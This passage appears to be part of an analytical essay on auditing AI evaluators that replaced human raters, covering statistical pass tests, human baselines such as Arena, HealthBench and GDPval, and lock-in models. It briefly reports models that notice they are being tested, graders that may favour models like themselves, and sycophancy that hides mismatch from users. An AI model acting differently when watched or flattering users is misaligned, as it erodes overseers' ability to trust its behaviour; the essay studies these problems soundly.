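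This version also works when different people label different items, as they usually do on crowdwork platforms. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, and fewer than 5% of less accurate models did. Omar and colleagues then ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations. When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, and no model passed on the other four.

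The test is least informative for some of the preference labels that AI feedback replaces. Human agreement was below 0.2 in most of the datasets in which people compared generated outputs. At that level, the loss of agreement that the test permits is large relative to the agreement itself, and in simulations even a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend collecting labels with agreement of at least 0.2 before running the test.

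### What 50 items can certify

If three people label 50 items each, their 150 labels can be enough to show that a model labels typical items much as they do, but show little about rare items. If 2% of a company's answers involve legal threats, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them. Even if the model matched the people on all 50 items, it could still disagree with them on up to 6% of all answers (at 95% confidence).

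The result also applies only to the exact model and prompt tested. Calderon and colleagues repeatedly drew three annotators and 100 items from a dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers. GPT-4o beat 55% of the annotators on average with a plain prompt, but only 3% when the prompt included four worked examples. On summaries, the same change helped GPT-4o mini, which went from beating none of the experts to 77% of them. A company that edits its evaluator's prompt after it passes an audit can't assume that the new version would pass.

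A pass therefore doesn't stay valid for a fixed period. It could hold for years if the company kept the same model, prompt and kind of material and people's standards didn't change, or it could become invalid the next day if the provider updated the model. As with an anchor set, rerunning the test on stored labels doesn't show how well the evaluator judges new kinds of answers.

Even if a model passed the test recently, that doesn't show it can replace people in an audit. The test rewards a model for matching a group of people, so mistakes that most of them make count as correct answers. It also doesn't check whether the model shares the mistakes of the evaluator being audited. A pass is better evidence for using the model's labels in training than for no longer collecting human labels for audits.

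### Using known error rates

If a company already knew how often its evaluator made each kind of mistake, it would hardly need new human labels. Suppose the evaluator flags 26% of answers as bad, and the company knows that it catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The true share of bad answers is then

(26% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 23%

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, calculate how much such knowledge is worth. When the error rates are known exactly, each human label is worth

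1 + (N / n) × ρ²

In the earlier example, N is 100,000, n is 500 and ρ² is 0.34, so each label would be worth about 70 instead of 1.5. This doesn't contradict the factor-of-two theorem, which assumes that the company has to learn about the evaluator from the labels in its sample.

Companies never know the rates exactly, so Shen and colleagues use ranges. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 20 bad ones. The evaluator flagged 16 of these, along with 8 of the 80 good ones. The method calculates a range for each rate that should contain the true value with 75% probability. Here the ranges would be roughly 67–87% for bad answers caught and 7–15% for good answers flagged. The method then looks for the share of bad answers that best fits all the human labels and evaluator verdicts, while keeping both rates within their ranges.

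The ranges come from the same human labels, so they add no outside knowledge. They mainly prevent implausible error-rate estimates when labels are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as having 10% more labels. A version that treated confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, and helped most when there were few labels.

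If a company assumes the wrong value for one of its evaluator's error rates, its estimate of the share of bad answers stays biased however much data it collects. In the example with 26% of answers flagged, a company that believed its evaluator wrongly flagged 5% of good answers instead of 10% would estimate that 28% of answers were bad instead of 23%. When failures are rare, a mistake about this rate distorts the estimate far more than an equally large mistake about the share of bad answers caught. If 2% of answers are bad, the effect is 49 times as large, because there are 49 good answers for every bad one.

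Shen and colleagues suggest that future methods could transfer error rates from tasks with many human labels to tasks with few. That could save far more labels than the current method, but only if the evaluator errs at similar rates on both tasks. Jiapeng Li's study of coding agents gives reason for caution. Using error rates from an agent's old version to correct scores for the new one made the comparison much less accurate.

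### Testing evaluators without human labels

The consistency checks that Feng and colleagues proposed don't need any human labels, which saves a lot of time. When the team asked 20 graduate-level researchers to compare pairs of answers, each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average, or 10.4 minutes when the answers were of similar quality. At 10.4 minutes each, 500 labels would take about 87 hours.

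For each question, the evaluator compares six answers in all 15 possible pairs, judging each pair in both orders. One score is the share of pairs in which reversing the order changes the verdict. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Both scores are zero for a perfectly consistent evaluator.

The method relies on the assumption that consistent evaluators are also accurate. The consistency scores had a correlation of nearly 0.9 with accuracy on RewardBench 2, another human-labelled benchmark, which was higher than their correlation with accuracy on LLMBar. This may be partly because some of the questions in the consistency test came from RewardBench 2. These correlations also don't show how often any particular model is wrong.

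If an evaluator always chose the answer it now rejects, both scores would stay the same, so they can't distinguish an evaluator from its exact opposite.

Consistency tests are still useful for choosing which evaluators to audit. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B gave incompatible verdicts on 76% when the order changed, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A company could rule out the Llama model on that basis without paying for human labels. It would still need them to find out how often the Gemini model was wrong.

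## Which human baselines remain for auditing AI evaluators

An outside auditor, such as a university group or a regulator's contractor, usually can't afford to collect thousands of human judgments and has to look for existing ones. In 2026 there are a great many, but most have at least one of four defects: an AI model may have helped make them, they cover the wrong kind of material, they are old, or only the company that paid for them can see them.

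### Votes from the public

The largest public source of human judgments is Arena, formerly LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports more than 10 million of these comparisons. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* reports that the text-only ranking was based on over 7.9 million votes on 394 models in August 2026.

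The votes are probably independent, because people come to the site to use the models and have little reason to ask another chatbot which answer to pick. The votes are also recent, and new models collect them quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered the ranking in November 2026 with 4,273 votes, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

But ITHome also notes that the ranking reflects users' preferences and isn't a test of ability. Votes from people who didn't check a refund deadline don't help an auditor find out whether an evaluator notices wrong deadlines. In 2026 Arena added a separate factuality index, which extracts checkable claims from the answers and verifies them.

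A ranking also leaves out the individual answers and votes, which an auditor needs to find an evaluator's mistakes. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn all the votes on a model into one score. An auditor can check whether an evaluator puts the models in the same order as Arena, but two evaluators could produce that order while making completely different mistakes.

Developers may have distorted the ranking too. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* describes an analysis by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT. They found that large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best one. Meta tested at least 27 before it released Llama 4. In the researchers' experiments, entering ten nearly identical versions could raise a model's score by around 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model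 with a 100-point lead wins 64% of comparisons. In November 2026, the first model led the tenth by only 29 points, which corresponds to winning 54%. LMArena disputes the claims.

The same analysis found that models from OpenAI and Google accounted for 61.4% of the data collected, and that training on such data improved a model's rank even when its results elsewhere got slightly worse. This matters for audits because a company can also train its evaluator on the votes. The evaluator would then agree with later voters partly because it had learned their tastes and mistakes.

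The companies that Arena ranks are also its customers. In its funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and The Next Web put LMArena's annualized revenue at $100 million by June. Anyone who relies on the ranking in an audit should know who pays for it, though these payments don't show that the ranking is biased.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* is a similar ranking, with roughly 7,000 to 24,000 votes for each of its leading models in March 2026. In the version for voice assistants, *Voice Showdown*, users who compare two spoken replies also indicate what was wrong with the loser: it misheard them, its content was insufficient or it sounded worse (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026). These reasons don't count towards the ranking, but they are more useful for an audit than votes alone because an auditor could use them to find out whether an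 evaluator overlooks a particular kind of fault. About 65% of the comparisons are in English, although the platform covers more than 60 languages, so there will be little evidence for many of them.

### Open preference datasets

Some researchers publish the individual comparisons, including the answers. Examples include the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' labelers compared and the ratings in HelpSteer2. An auditor can run an evaluator on the same answers and look at every disagreement with the human raters.

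But a preference dataset may contain no human preferences. GPT-4 gave the scores in UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset from 2023, so comparing an evaluator with those scores would measure its agreement with GPT-4. Newer datasets can be harder to classify because some procedures combine a language model with human curation, as the one behind Skywork's reward models does. To use such a dataset as a reference, an auditor would need to know whether a person chose the winner of each comparison and what that person had seen before choosing.

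No one seems to have published a count of how much open preference data is AI-labelled, and such a count could easily mislead. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, one human label cost as much as 11 AI labels. If developers spent equal amounts on both, about 92% of the labels would come from AI, even if there were more human labels than ever. For an audit, the number of human labels on the right kind of material matters more than their share of the total.

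Human labels collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are the least likely to have been made with AI help. But the answers in those datasets came from much weaker models, and today's evaluators may have seen the labels in training. Newer datasets contain more relevant answers, but it is harder to be sure that people judged them without AI help.

### Health answers judged by physicians

Expert-graded tests catch mistakes that ordinary voters would miss. The best documented is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then grades each answer against these criteria.

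Physicians wrote HealthBench's grading criteria, but a model applies them, so an auditor can't treat a HealthBench score as a human judgment. Another model may also grade the same answers differently. *MedPsy* (2026) graded HealthBench answers with three AI models. The ranking of the tested models stayed mostly the same, but one grader always gave the highest scores and another always gave the lowest. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three strong graders from different families compared pairs of answers from an experiment in which a model had inserted errors. Exactly two of the three agreed on the winner or a tie for 53.6% of the pairs, and each gave a different result for 8.8%, so all three agreed on only about 38%.

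OpenAI also collected physicians' own verdicts on some of the answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and most were judged by two physicians. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Across HealthBench's published comparisons, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the model and a physician.

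By this measure, the AI grader does as well as a physician, but neither does very well. The physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time. Two people giving that verdict at random, at the same rate, would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5%, which is only about a third lower.

Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would barely help, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. An auditor could therefore improve the labels by rewriting unclear cases, but probably only modestly, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the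 variation in disagreement.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, includes a newer test of AI graders on 52 English cases that physicians had already labeled. The graders' agreement with the physicians scored 0.667–0.674, slightly below the physicians' agreement with one another, which scored 0.728. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and random guessing would give about 0.5.

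For the Japanese cases, two physicians labelled the answers and a final version settled their differences. The physicians' score against each other was 0.756, but against the final labels it was 0.858 for one and 0.898 for the other. Which of these figures an auditor uses as the human standard makes a large difference. A grader that scored 0.80 against the final labels would beat 0.756, but it would still be further from those labels than either physician. (The physicians have an advantage here, since the final labels are partly their own.)

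### Work judged by people in the same job

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or preparing a sales forecast. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created the tasks. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The experts sometimes had clues, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

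OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a value of 1 if the model's work won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work won. Agreement on one comparison is

1 − |H − A|

where H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. If the expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls it a tie, they agree by 0.5. On average, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

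The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. The experts score about 21 points above that floor and the grader about 16, so the grader is roughly three quarters of the way from useless to expert. The grader also agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it favoured models like itself. That makes it least reliable for the models OpenAI presumably most wants to evaluate. The researchers don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

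Access to expert verdicts is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks and offers the automatic grader to the public, but anyone who wants expert verdicts on a new model has to recruit new experts. The main results used nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so one expert would need about a year of full-time work to do them all. Few outside auditors can pay for that with every new release.

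### When agreement figures mislead

Other expert-graded tests report agreement that looks better than GDPval's or seems close to the human level, but the details are less reassuring. *MKA* (2026) had people and an AI grader check professional work against pass-or-fail criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people and an AI judge scored answers to business cases. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 AI judges with three expert annotators on 1,994 items. The table lists their results with those of the two OpenAI tests. The rows use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

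| Test and measure | Between people | Between AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, English cases in *JHealthBench-L* (average F1) | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| GDPval (agreement, ties count as half) | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *MKA* (same verdict on a criterion) | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Business cases (scores within 10 points) | 46.7% | 40% |
| *Judge's Verdict* (kappa, where 0 is chance) | 0.801 | 0.813 for the top-ranked judge |

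*MKA* reports that its AI grader matches 96.4% of human agreement. People contradicted one another on 0.2% of verdicts, while the AI grader contradicted them on 3.8%, or 19 times as often. Because people disagreed so rarely, most of that 3.8% is probably the grader's error, which makes the human verdicts an unusually good reference for auditing it. However, criteria on which three people nearly always agree may leave out the hard parts of professional judgment.

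In the business test, how far the experts agreed with the AI judge depended on what they were asked to do. They first graded answers on their own, and only 40% of the judge's scores came within ten points of theirs, with the judge 6.4 points more lenient on average. When the experts then reviewed the automatic grading, they found 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Both results can be true, since a grade may be reasonable without being the one an expert would have given. But an auditor who had only the experts' approval would not have noticed that the judge was too lenient.

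Human graders also agree much more in some fields than in others. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people who graded exams on Linux commands agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.949 out of 1. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law scored 0.367 on the same measure and all agreed on only 3 of 20 statements. An AI evaluator could be excellent at tax law and still often disagree with any one of those graders. An auditor therefore has to measure how far experts agree before using their judgments as a reference.

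*Judge's Verdict* has the most carefully described annotators. Han and colleagues at Nvidia used professionals with a degree, relevant expertise and experience of similar work. The annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. They compared answers with a correct reference answer and gave full, half or no credit. An AI judge counted as "human-like" if its agreement with the annotators was within one standard deviation of their agreement with each other. Of the 54 judges, 23 met this standard, and another four agreed with the annotators more than the annotators did with each other.

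The researchers acknowledge that this "super-consistent" judging could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of complex cases. The top-ranked judge, Mixtral 8x22B, was also one of the four models that wrote the answers, so it sometimes judged its own, which may or may not have affected its ranking. The standard deviation is also unreliable because three annotators form only three pairs.

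Newer judges didn't agree more closely with the annotators. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation with them, while the chat version of GPT-5 ranked 33rd. GPT-5 may be a worse judge of these answers, or it may notice mistakes that the annotators overlooked. To find out which, the auditor would need someone to re-examine the disagreements without knowing who gave each verdict. Even then, the result would apply only to answers checked against a reference, and many evaluators have to work without one.

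### Private raters and user feedback

Developers have better-matched data than any of these baselines, because their contractors can judge the current product's answers to real requests soon after it produces them. Outsiders know little about these judgments. As Anthropic's disclosures show, a company may confirm that it uses crowdworkers without publishing how many judgments they make or what they see before judging. An auditor who gets access should ask for the instructions and the order of the screens as well as the labels, because the labels alone don't show whether a rater had already seen the evaluator's verdict.

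Feedback from users is the most plentiful human baseline. Companies can record when a user corrects an answer, repeats a request or gives up. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Arena's mode for AI agents uses confirmed successes and user corrections instead of simple votes, and recorded over 160,000 tasks in one week.

Records of user complaints and corrections can reveal faults that users notice. If a customer complains that a promised refund never arrived, the company learns about an error that its evaluator may have missed. But users who believe a wrong answer don't correct it, so the most convincing mistakes don't appear in these records. The users who respond also aren't a random sample, because annoyed people are probably more likely to respond. An auditor can use complaints to collect examples of evaluator errors, but not to estimate how common such errors are.

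### One person and 65 transcripts

Published evaluations often rely on a much smaller human check. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies safety tests in which one AI model acts out a scenario to see how another behaves. Models sometimes remark that they are probably being tested, which makes their good behaviour less convincing. The researchers developed ways to make the scenarios more realistic and used AI judges to score, from 1 to 10, how clearly a model showed that it suspected a test.

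The researchers chose a judge using the 72 transcripts, out of 352, that at least one AI judge had flagged. One author rated 65 of these, leaving out seven in languages the author couldn't assess, and read every judge's verdict and reasons while rating. The rater didn't know the tested model's name, the judges' identities, or which transcripts came from the more realistic scenarios, although eight ratings were done before this blinding was in place.

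Scores from Anthropic's Opus 5 had a correlation of 0.82 with the author's ratings when it scored only this behaviour, and 0.76 when it scored about forty behaviours at once. Its scores in the second case were also a full point lower than the author's on average. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 reached only 0.25, even when it scored just the one behaviour. The researchers settled on the average of the scores from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

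The comparison is good enough to reject GPT-5.4. Reading the judges' reasons might have pulled the author towards the more persuasive ones, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The smaller differences are less certain. The correlation of about 0.8 is probably higher than it would be with a reader who hadn't seen the verdicts, as the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests. With only one rater, we also can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement is the judge's error and how much is the author's.

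No one read the 280 unflagged transcripts, so the check can't reveal cases that every judge missed. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but it also affects another of their results. They used the author's ratings to confirm that models suspected a test less often in the more realistic scenarios, and they counted each unflagged transcript in the comparison as showing no suspicion. If realistic scenarios make models express suspicion more subtly, the judges would miss more of it there, and the technique would look more effective than it is.

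Having a second person read 60 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, without seeing any verdicts, would have been a modest but useful extra check. If none of them showed suspicion, the researchers could be 95% confident that the judges had missed suspicion in no more than about 5% of the unflagged transcripts. The researchers had no human labels for another measure, whether a scenario stayed faithful to its instructions, and used the judge set-up that had worked best for suspicion.

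Anthropic's index of the pace of AI development, published in September 2026, needs a similar check because the company used its own models as raters. Staff who did the work could rate a random sample of it, but their answers might not be accurate either. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report by the outside testing organisation METR, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. People who can see the work but have no stake in the result would be better raters.

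### Tests, guidelines and outcomes

Some questions don't need a human rater. A program can check whether software passes its tests, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. These checks avoid the problem of human raters getting tired or copying a chatbot. They can still be wrong, like the faulty software tests in Jiapeng Li's study, but their errors are probably less correlated with the AI evaluator's.

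Automatic checks usually cover only part of what an evaluator has to judge. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, tests AI agents on 100 cases in a simulated system of patient records. A program can confirm that an agent changed a record correctly, but judging the agent's reasoning and notes requires a rubric, so the 670 checkpoints combine both methods. An auditor could use the automatic checks to catch an evaluator that approves a wrong entry, but not one that approves bad reasoning.

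Medical guidelines are a slightly stronger baseline because they contain experts' considered views. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI's neglect of real treatment outcomes, compared official guidelines with the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinicians' questions. Of the 985 criteria that concerned medicine, 881 had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. The other 150 criteria concerned matters that medical guidelines don't settle, such as formatting or asking for more context. An AI model did the matching and people checked part of its work, so this comparison also depends partly on an AI evaluator.

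Real outcomes are the most independent reference, since a patient's recovery doesn't depend on what any model or doctor thought of the advice. But outcomes take months or years, and a patient may recover in spite of bad advice. They also don't settle what counts as a good result. Suppose one treatment tends to add a year of life and another leaves patients in less pain. Even with precise data on both effects, people would disagree about which treatment an AI model should recommend. An auditor has to ask people what they want, because that is the only thing an evaluator can be wrong about when it scores an answer to such a question.

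### What an outside audit guarantees

Requiring companies to hire an outside auditor doesn't guarantee a human baseline. The auditor could score the company's outputs with a second AI model and report no problems because that model mostly agrees with the company's evaluator. That agreement would be weak evidence, since frontier judges share so many mistakes. An audit rule would have to require that people judge a random sample of outputs without seeing any AI verdict, and that the auditor publish how often those people agreed with one another. Otherwise, an audit based on 65 preselected transcripts and one based on 1,000 independent judgments could both count as human-validated.

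The auditor also needs access to the outputs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on that subject as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". An auditor who depends on such releases can hire excellent raters and still have no say in what they rate. If the company or its evaluator picks the transcripts, the raters may confirm every verdict they are shown and never see the evaluator's worst mistakes.

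## Whether the loss can be reversed or becomes permanent

Suppose a company replaced its human raters with an AI evaluator five years ago, and the evaluator has always scored confident replies too highly. Each new assistant has learned to sound a little more certain, and each new evaluator has been trained on the previous one's labels. The company could hire human raters again at any time, but it might not think to, and the new raters might not object to the confident replies.

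### Lock-in and path dependence

Value lock-in means that, in practice, nobody can change a set of priorities any more. Path dependence is weaker, because earlier choices make change difficult but still possible. The company faces path dependence if it only has to pay for new labels, retrain its evaluator and put up with complaints from customers who liked the old tone.

There is no sharp line between a reversible loss and a permanent one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a situation can last indefinitely because the people in power never will change it, even though they could. He borrows a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in once its long-run outcome, which used to be quite uncertain, has narrowed to a much smaller set of likely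 possibilities. MacAskill accepts that this definition makes lock-in little more than a large amount of predictable path dependence.

Making the loss completely permanent would take much more than an AI evaluator. In one of MacAskill's examples, a dominant world power builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and has it enforce a constitution. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. Checking against the original resembles using an anchor set, except that its purpose is to stop anyone from changing the standard.

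Replacing human raters does not give any company that kind of control. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier argument of MacAskill's, Robin Hanson doubts that a single AI could suddenly take over. He adds that whoever ruled Earth would still face competition from aliens in about a billion years. A company's faulty evaluator would matter even if the fault lasted only ten years.

### What a correction requires

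People can correct a faulty evaluator only if they notice the fault, have a reference other than the evaluator itself, and are able and willing to retrain or replace it.

Replacing human raters makes faults much harder to notice, because someone then has to decide to look for them, usually before any sign of one appears.

The reference deteriorates more slowly. The company still has its old labels, although they become less relevant as products and standards change, and it can collect new ones. But it may have lost its experienced raters. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiments became much more accurate with practice, so a new team would probably make more mistakes at first and have to label more items to detect the same change.

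Replacing human raters barely reduces a company's ability to retrain its evaluator on new human labels. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, collecting as many labels as the 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries would cost about $43,000. Labels from doctors or lawyers would cost far more, but a company that can afford to train language models can probably afford some of them. A customer who rents an evaluator can't retrain it, but they couldn't do so when they employed raters either.

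Whether a company would be willing to reverse the loss is harder to judge. Managers who see the evaluator's scores rise every quarter have little reason to pay for a correction. Jain and colleagues raise the related concern that if AI working alone consistently outperforms people working with AI, there will be little reason to keep people involved in most decisions. A company might therefore stop maintaining its human reference ratings because its evaluator seems so good.

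All of this favours acting early. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, list several ways in which errors could reinforce themselves: annotators hand their work to AI models, AI use influences annotators' judgments, and AI models evaluate the safety of other AI models. By the time anyone understands the effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before much is known about the disease.

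Kolt and colleagues argue by analogy with other complex systems and don't measure how fast errors in AI feedback spread. They also expect that checking by hand won't scale and that automated evaluation may become necessary despite its risks. But following their advice here takes little effort, because a company that plans to replace its raters can have them label a baseline set of examples before they leave.

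### A loop of mutual trust

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise argument that the loss becomes permanent. It models a group of people and one AI, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking new measurements, with small random errors, and combines them with the AI's reported estimate. The AI learns from the people's reported estimates and broadcasts the result.

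The human and the AI each mistakenly treat the other's report as independent evidence. Suppose a woman thinks the answer is 7. The AI learns this from her, becomes more confident in 7 and tells her so. She takes its report as confirmation, and so counts her own opinion twice. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers make the same mistake when they treat preference data as a source of truth that the model hasn't influenced.

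How far each side trusts the other determines what happens next. A trust of 0.1 means that a person treats the AI's stated confidence as worth a tenth of its face value. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person, λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, and N counts all the people plus the AI, then the loop amplifies itself when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With one AI and 100 people, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in both directions. Suppose the AI has one unit of confidence in some estimate. Each person takes on a tenth of a unit, and the AI takes back a tenth of that from each of them, for a total of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 unit. With a trust of 0.2, four units come back, while with 0.05 only a quarter of a unit comes back and the echo dies out.

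Above the threshold, confidence from the loop grows exponentially, while confidence from real measurements grows only in proportion to their number, so new measurements soon have almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the true value with probability zero above the threshold and probability one below it. In their numerical tests, the group found the true value when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false one in every run when it was 1.1.

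This is a theorem, so the conclusion holds if the assumptions do. But it counts any value that isn't exactly right as "false". If 100 people start with unbiased measurements, their average is probably close to the truth, so the group may end up certain of something only slightly wrong. A larger danger, which the model doesn't cover, is that the right answer later changes and people who have stopped giving weight to new measurements don't notice.

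The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. With a million users, a trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues warn against this reading because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also concede that other factors counteract the loop, such as people's fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data. How these factors interact with the loop is an open question.

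Mathematically, people who ignore the AI add nothing to the loop, even if it keeps learning from them, so one remedy is for some people to stop consulting it. Suppose 100 people and the AI trust each other at 0.12, which gives a product of 100 × 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.44. If 40 of the people stop consulting the AI, the product falls to 60 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.86, and everyone converges on the truth, including the 60 who still consult it. At least in this model, raters with independent judgment could therefore protect people who still consult the AI, as well as the audit they work on.

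### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with language models in place of people. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model simulated an authority that read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary. On every topic, the opinions ended up clustered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

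That result is more surprising than convergence on the average, but it is weak evidence about people. The instructions required the agents to consult the authority and specified how far to trust it, and the agents received no other new evidence. A real person who reads that her town's school is closing has a reason to reconsider her view of population decline, whatever a chatbot tells her.

The researchers looked for evidence from actual users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted concepts from people's own messages, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a new version of the model is released.

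Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The second prediction had more support, since the trend turned downward at all three version changes with data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People might also write about a narrower range of moral and political subjects without changing their views. WildChat contains no preference labels, so even a clear result would show that people's messages had become more alike, not that raters had become worse at judging AI outputs.

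### How reliance can hide the need for correction

In the lock-in model, people end up certain of something false. A more recent model describes how they could fall behind a changing society without feeling that anything is wrong. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each simulated person an AI assistant that learns the person's values and also influences them. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

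change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

V is the person's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the norms that currently suit society. The assistant's picture is always slightly out of date, so it pulls the person back towards earlier values with strength α. Experience pulls the person towards the current norms with strength w, and λ is how fast the assistant learns.

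The table uses these equations with the paper's default values for w (0.05), λ (0.1) and the speed at which norms change (0.002 per step). In the last column, the norms instead jump once and then stay fixed.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Person's lag behind the norms | Mismatch between person and assistant | Steps to close half the gap after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | about 14 |
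| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | about 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | about 80 |

In the model, a stronger influence makes the person lag much further behind society but doesn't change the mismatch between the person's values and the assistant's. People use the assistant less only when they sense that mismatch. With a mismatch of 0.02, they keep using it 99.8% of the time, whether they are slightly behind society or six times further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

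Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the mismatch from users. If the mismatch grew to 0.5, people who could see it would use the assistant only 29% of the time. If sycophancy hid 80% of the mismatch's effect, they would use it 78% of the time.

In these equations, the result is closer to path dependence than to value lock-in, the term Tomašev and colleagues use. The last column shows that after a single jump, the person always catches up eventually. In one of their simulations, a population under strong influence stayed badly out of step after an extreme change in norms, but that run ended 120 steps after the change. If large changes kept coming, people might never catch up.

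In an extension of the model, society's norms also follow what people currently value. If norms and people follow each other equally readily, norms move at half the pace that outside events would otherwise set, even without any influence from assistants. With an assistant influence of 0.5, norms move at a seventh of the pace that outside events would otherwise set. The assistants therefore also slow changes in the standard that would show how far behind people are.

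The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when its user falls behind. This works well in the simulations, where the program has access to the current norms. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant would have to rely on indirect signals. It would need a reference for what people ought to value now, which is harder to obtain than a reference for how people rate a summary.

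Falling behind isn't always bad, either. In the model, every change in norms is worth following, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that some are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant anchored to people's earlier values might then protect them.

### Raters whose values have changed

Both models raise a problem that better labelling procedures can't solve. A company can hide the evaluator's verdicts, disable pasting and watch its raters work, but those precautions protect judgments only during the session. If AI has already changed what the raters value, their errors may match the evaluator's even though they have never seen its verdicts.

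Suppose the evaluator approves 100 bad replies because they sound confident. Raters today might reject 80 of them, but after years of reading confident chatbot answers, they might reject only 50. As with raters who start copying, the drop in disagreement would make the evaluator look better.

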